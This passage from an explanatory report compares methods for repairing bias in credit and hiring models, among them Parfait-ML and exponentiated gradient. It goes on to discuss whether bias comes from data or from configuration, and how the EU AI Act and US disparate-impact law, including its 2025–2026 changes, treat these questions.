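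In tests on nine datasets with three algorithms, this linear correction improved fairness more than four other methods did, with a smaller or comparable loss of performance. However, it can leave more complicated proxies in place, and the developer must know each new applicant's group to adjust that applicant's features. It also discards useful information if the income difference reflects a real difference in ability to repay.

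### Repairing the settings

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also used Parfait-ML, their tool for finding the fairest and least fair settings, as a repair. They let it search for six minutes and kept the configuration with the lowest disparity. They compared this repair with exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly retrains an algorithm under a fairness constraint, reweighting the training records each time. The method picks one of the resulting models at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

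The comparison covered 24 cases, with four algorithms tested on each of six tasks. The researchers report that exponentiated gradient significantly reduced the EOD in 18 cases and Parfait-ML in 23. The figure of 23 can't be right, because two of the default models already had an EOD of zero and a third case shows no clear change. The printed results support 21. Several figures for support vector machines are also identical to those for random forests, which suggests a copying error.

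The table gives the accuracy and EOD for four of the cases.

| Algorithm and task | Default settings | Exponentiated gradient | Parfait-ML | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Adult by sex | 84.0%; 0.054 | 79.0%; 0.054 | 84.0%; 0.050 | 79.4%; 0.001 |
| Random forest, German Credit by sex | 74.0%; 0.116 | 70.4%; 0.083 | 78.1%; 0.001 | 70.8%; 0.005 |
| Logistic regression, German Credit by sex | 74.4%; 0.171 | 74.5%; 0.250 | 75.2%; 0.006 | 74.3%; 0.016 |
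| Decision tree, Adult by sex | 80.2%; 0.033 | 82.6%; 0.021 | 79.9%; 0.002 | 82.7%; 0.009 |

In the first case, Parfait-ML failed when used alone. Combining the methods removed nearly all the disparity but lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points, leaving it only about three points above that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues conclude that combining Parfait-ML with exponentiated gradient works better than either method alone, provided that exponentiated gradient does not increase the disparity by itself. That condition explains the third row, where exponentiated gradient did increase the disparity, but not the second, where it reduced the disparity and adding it to Parfait-ML still lowered accuracy by seven points with no benefit. In the last row, the combination raised accuracy by almost three points but slightly widened the gap.

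Parfait-ML did better than Fairway in six of twelve cases and worse in two. However, the rival method is labeled FLASH in the results, which is the name of Fairway's tuning routine, so the comparison may have left out Fairway's step that deletes records. For logistic regression on German Credit, FLASH reached an EOD of zero at an accuracy of 70.4%, about the same accuracy as approving every applicant. Parfait-ML reached 76.1% with an EOD of 0.055.

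Fairway's results also depended on which hyperparameters it tuned. When the researchers added three more to its search, the EOD by sex for logistic regression on COMPAS rose from zero to 0.031, and accuracy fell from 97.1% to 89.7%.

Like Parfait-ML's ranges, these values come from data on the same people the search used to choose the configurations, so a developer should expect a larger gap when the software is in use.

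### Does a successful repair show where the fault lay?

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the cause of bias partly from what reduces it. They postulate that unbalanced data and bad labels cause bias, change both, and find that the disparity shrinks. By the same reasoning, Parfait-ML's success would show that settings were the cause. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues don't draw that conclusion and still call the dataset "arguably the main source" of discrimination. Robles Herrera and colleagues used almost the same words two years later.

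They are right not to draw that conclusion, because a setting can offset a fault in the data. At the bank with false labels, for example, a cut-off of 0.45 closed the gap.

Changing the data can also have the same effect as changing the cut-off. Suppose a share r of a group's records have the favourable label, and the developer balances the group so that half of them do. In a well-fitted model, this multiplies each member's predicted odds of the favourable label by (1 − r)/r. Someone who scored r before balancing now scores 0.5.

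In Adult, r is about 0.30 for men and 0.11 for women. Balancing each sex and keeping a cut-off of 0.5 therefore has roughly the same effect as leaving the data alone and using cut-offs of 0.30 for men and 0.11 for women. The equivalence is only approximate for Fair-SMOTE, because it also deletes records and adds synthetic ones that differ somewhat from real ones. Still, much of its effect could be described as either a data repair or a configuration repair, so its success doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

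A bank that suspects false labels can get more direct evidence by checking a sample of group B's recorded defaulters against the bank's payment records. If it suspects a hyperparameter instead, it can change only that setting, retrain on several samples and measure the disparity on people whose records it has not used before.

The diagnosis also affects how long a repair lasts. Suppose the bank keeps the false labels and relies on the cut-off of 0.45. If the share of group B's qualified people who have false labels later rises from 20% to 30%, the group's score falls to 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the bank refuses everyone in the group. Correcting the labels would have prevented this. A bank that can't correct them may still be right to lower the cut-off, but it needs to keep testing.

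### Official views of where bias comes from

In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270), guidance that describes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions. Human bias comes from how people build systems and interpret their results. Statistical and computational bias arises in datasets and algorithms.

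NIST argues that efforts to reduce bias have concentrated on datasets and algorithms and neglected the institutions and people around them. Its guidance, which is not binding, puts data and configuration in the same category, so it does not rank one against the other. But NIST rejects the idea that repairing a dataset is enough.

Meding (2025) similarly argues in *It's complicated* that most researchers emphasise inequalities in data, but that design decisions and unequal power in society also lead to unfair results. A recital to the EU's AI Act likewise mentions datasets, especially historical ones, only as an example of a source of bias.

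### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, including software for recruitment and credit scoring. Its most detailed rules on bias are about data. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

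Several of these details fit the experimental evidence well. The rules cover validation data, and in the mammogram study by Stanley and colleagues, false validation labels caused most of the harm to the largest group. The rules also address more than representation, which matters because a group can be well represented in records that describe it inaccurately.

Article 10 isn't purely about data either, since the practices it regulates include "the relevant design choices" and assumptions about what the data measure. Regulating those assumptions would cover the health program that used cost to represent need, which a rule against errors alone would not.

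Other parts of the Act apply to the system as a whole:

- **Risk management.** Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through design where technically feasible. They must test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both. If a system keeps learning in use, the same article requires the provider to limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs.
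- **Documentation.** Annex IV requires a description of the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory effects.

None of these provisions sets a maximum EOD or requires every provider to use the same measure, so providers have some freedom to choose the test. The multiverse experiment by Simson and colleagues showed that this choice can change a model's score from one extreme to the other. Providers keep some of this freedom even though they must fix the measure in advance.

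Technical standards may eventually settle more of the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for AI providers, on quality management.

Partly because of these delays, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not yet apply.

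| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on those dates are generally exempt unless their designs later change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could make the distinction between data and design legally important, because the provision does not specify whether retraining the same design on new records counts as a design change. Another recital equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which covers unplanned changes affecting compliance, so retraining might count in some cases.

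The new Article 4a already allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI.

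Discrimination remains unlawful during the postponement because older EU directives already prohibit it in areas such as employment, whatever tool the employer uses. Meding explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and requires no intent. Indirect discrimination arises from an apparently neutral practice, which an organisation can justify by a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

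A bank that openly used a lower cut-off for women than for men would risk a claim of direct discrimination. Repairing a model by balancing its training data within each sex can have nearly the same effect as a lower cut-off. A hyperparameter search can use group membership only to measure the results, without giving the model access to it, so this repair may be easier to defend.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

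American law has a test that comes close to asking what another configuration would have done. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, in 1991. A claim of disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a group from a neutral practice, proceeds in three steps:

1. The worker shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
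3. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Official commentary on lending rules long used a similar idea. A lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact if the practice met a legitimate business need that less discriminatory means could not reasonably meet as well.

A court can apply the test without deciding which source is the main one. Parfait-ML found models on Adult that were similarly accurate but differed in fairness, and a court comparing two of them would not have to decide whether the disparity began in the census records. A fairer model could just as well come from a new feature, corrected labels or a different prediction target.

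Deciding when an alternative serves "as well" is hard. Suppose one model makes 1,500 mistakes on 10,000 applications and another makes 1,550 but has half the disparity. Title VII doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up. The difference could also be due to chance, and if the recorded labels are biased, the model with more recorded mistakes may actually be more accurate. The improvability test by Auerbach and colleagues accounts for chance, but it can't correct the labels.

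Access to data is another obstacle. An applicant who has seen only a rejection letter can't train a competing model. Finding an alternative model usually requires the employer's or lender's own data, which the applicant may get only through a lawsuit.

Federal policy has moved sharply away from disparate impact since President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the NCLC, a consumer law centre critical of the change, describes a government-wide effort to remove disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. Later in 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, deleted disparate impact from its fair lending handbook, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

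The largest change for lending software came on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page states the bureau's new position that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026.

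On the CFPB's reading, a lender would not break this Act merely by keeping a model when an equally good and less discriminatory one was available. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept that reading.

Other laws still give lenders and employers reasons to look for alternatives. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can bring disparate-impact claims even if federal agencies do not. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows such claims. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict anti-discrimination rules, so a bank that lends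 nationally may have to meet different standards for the same model.
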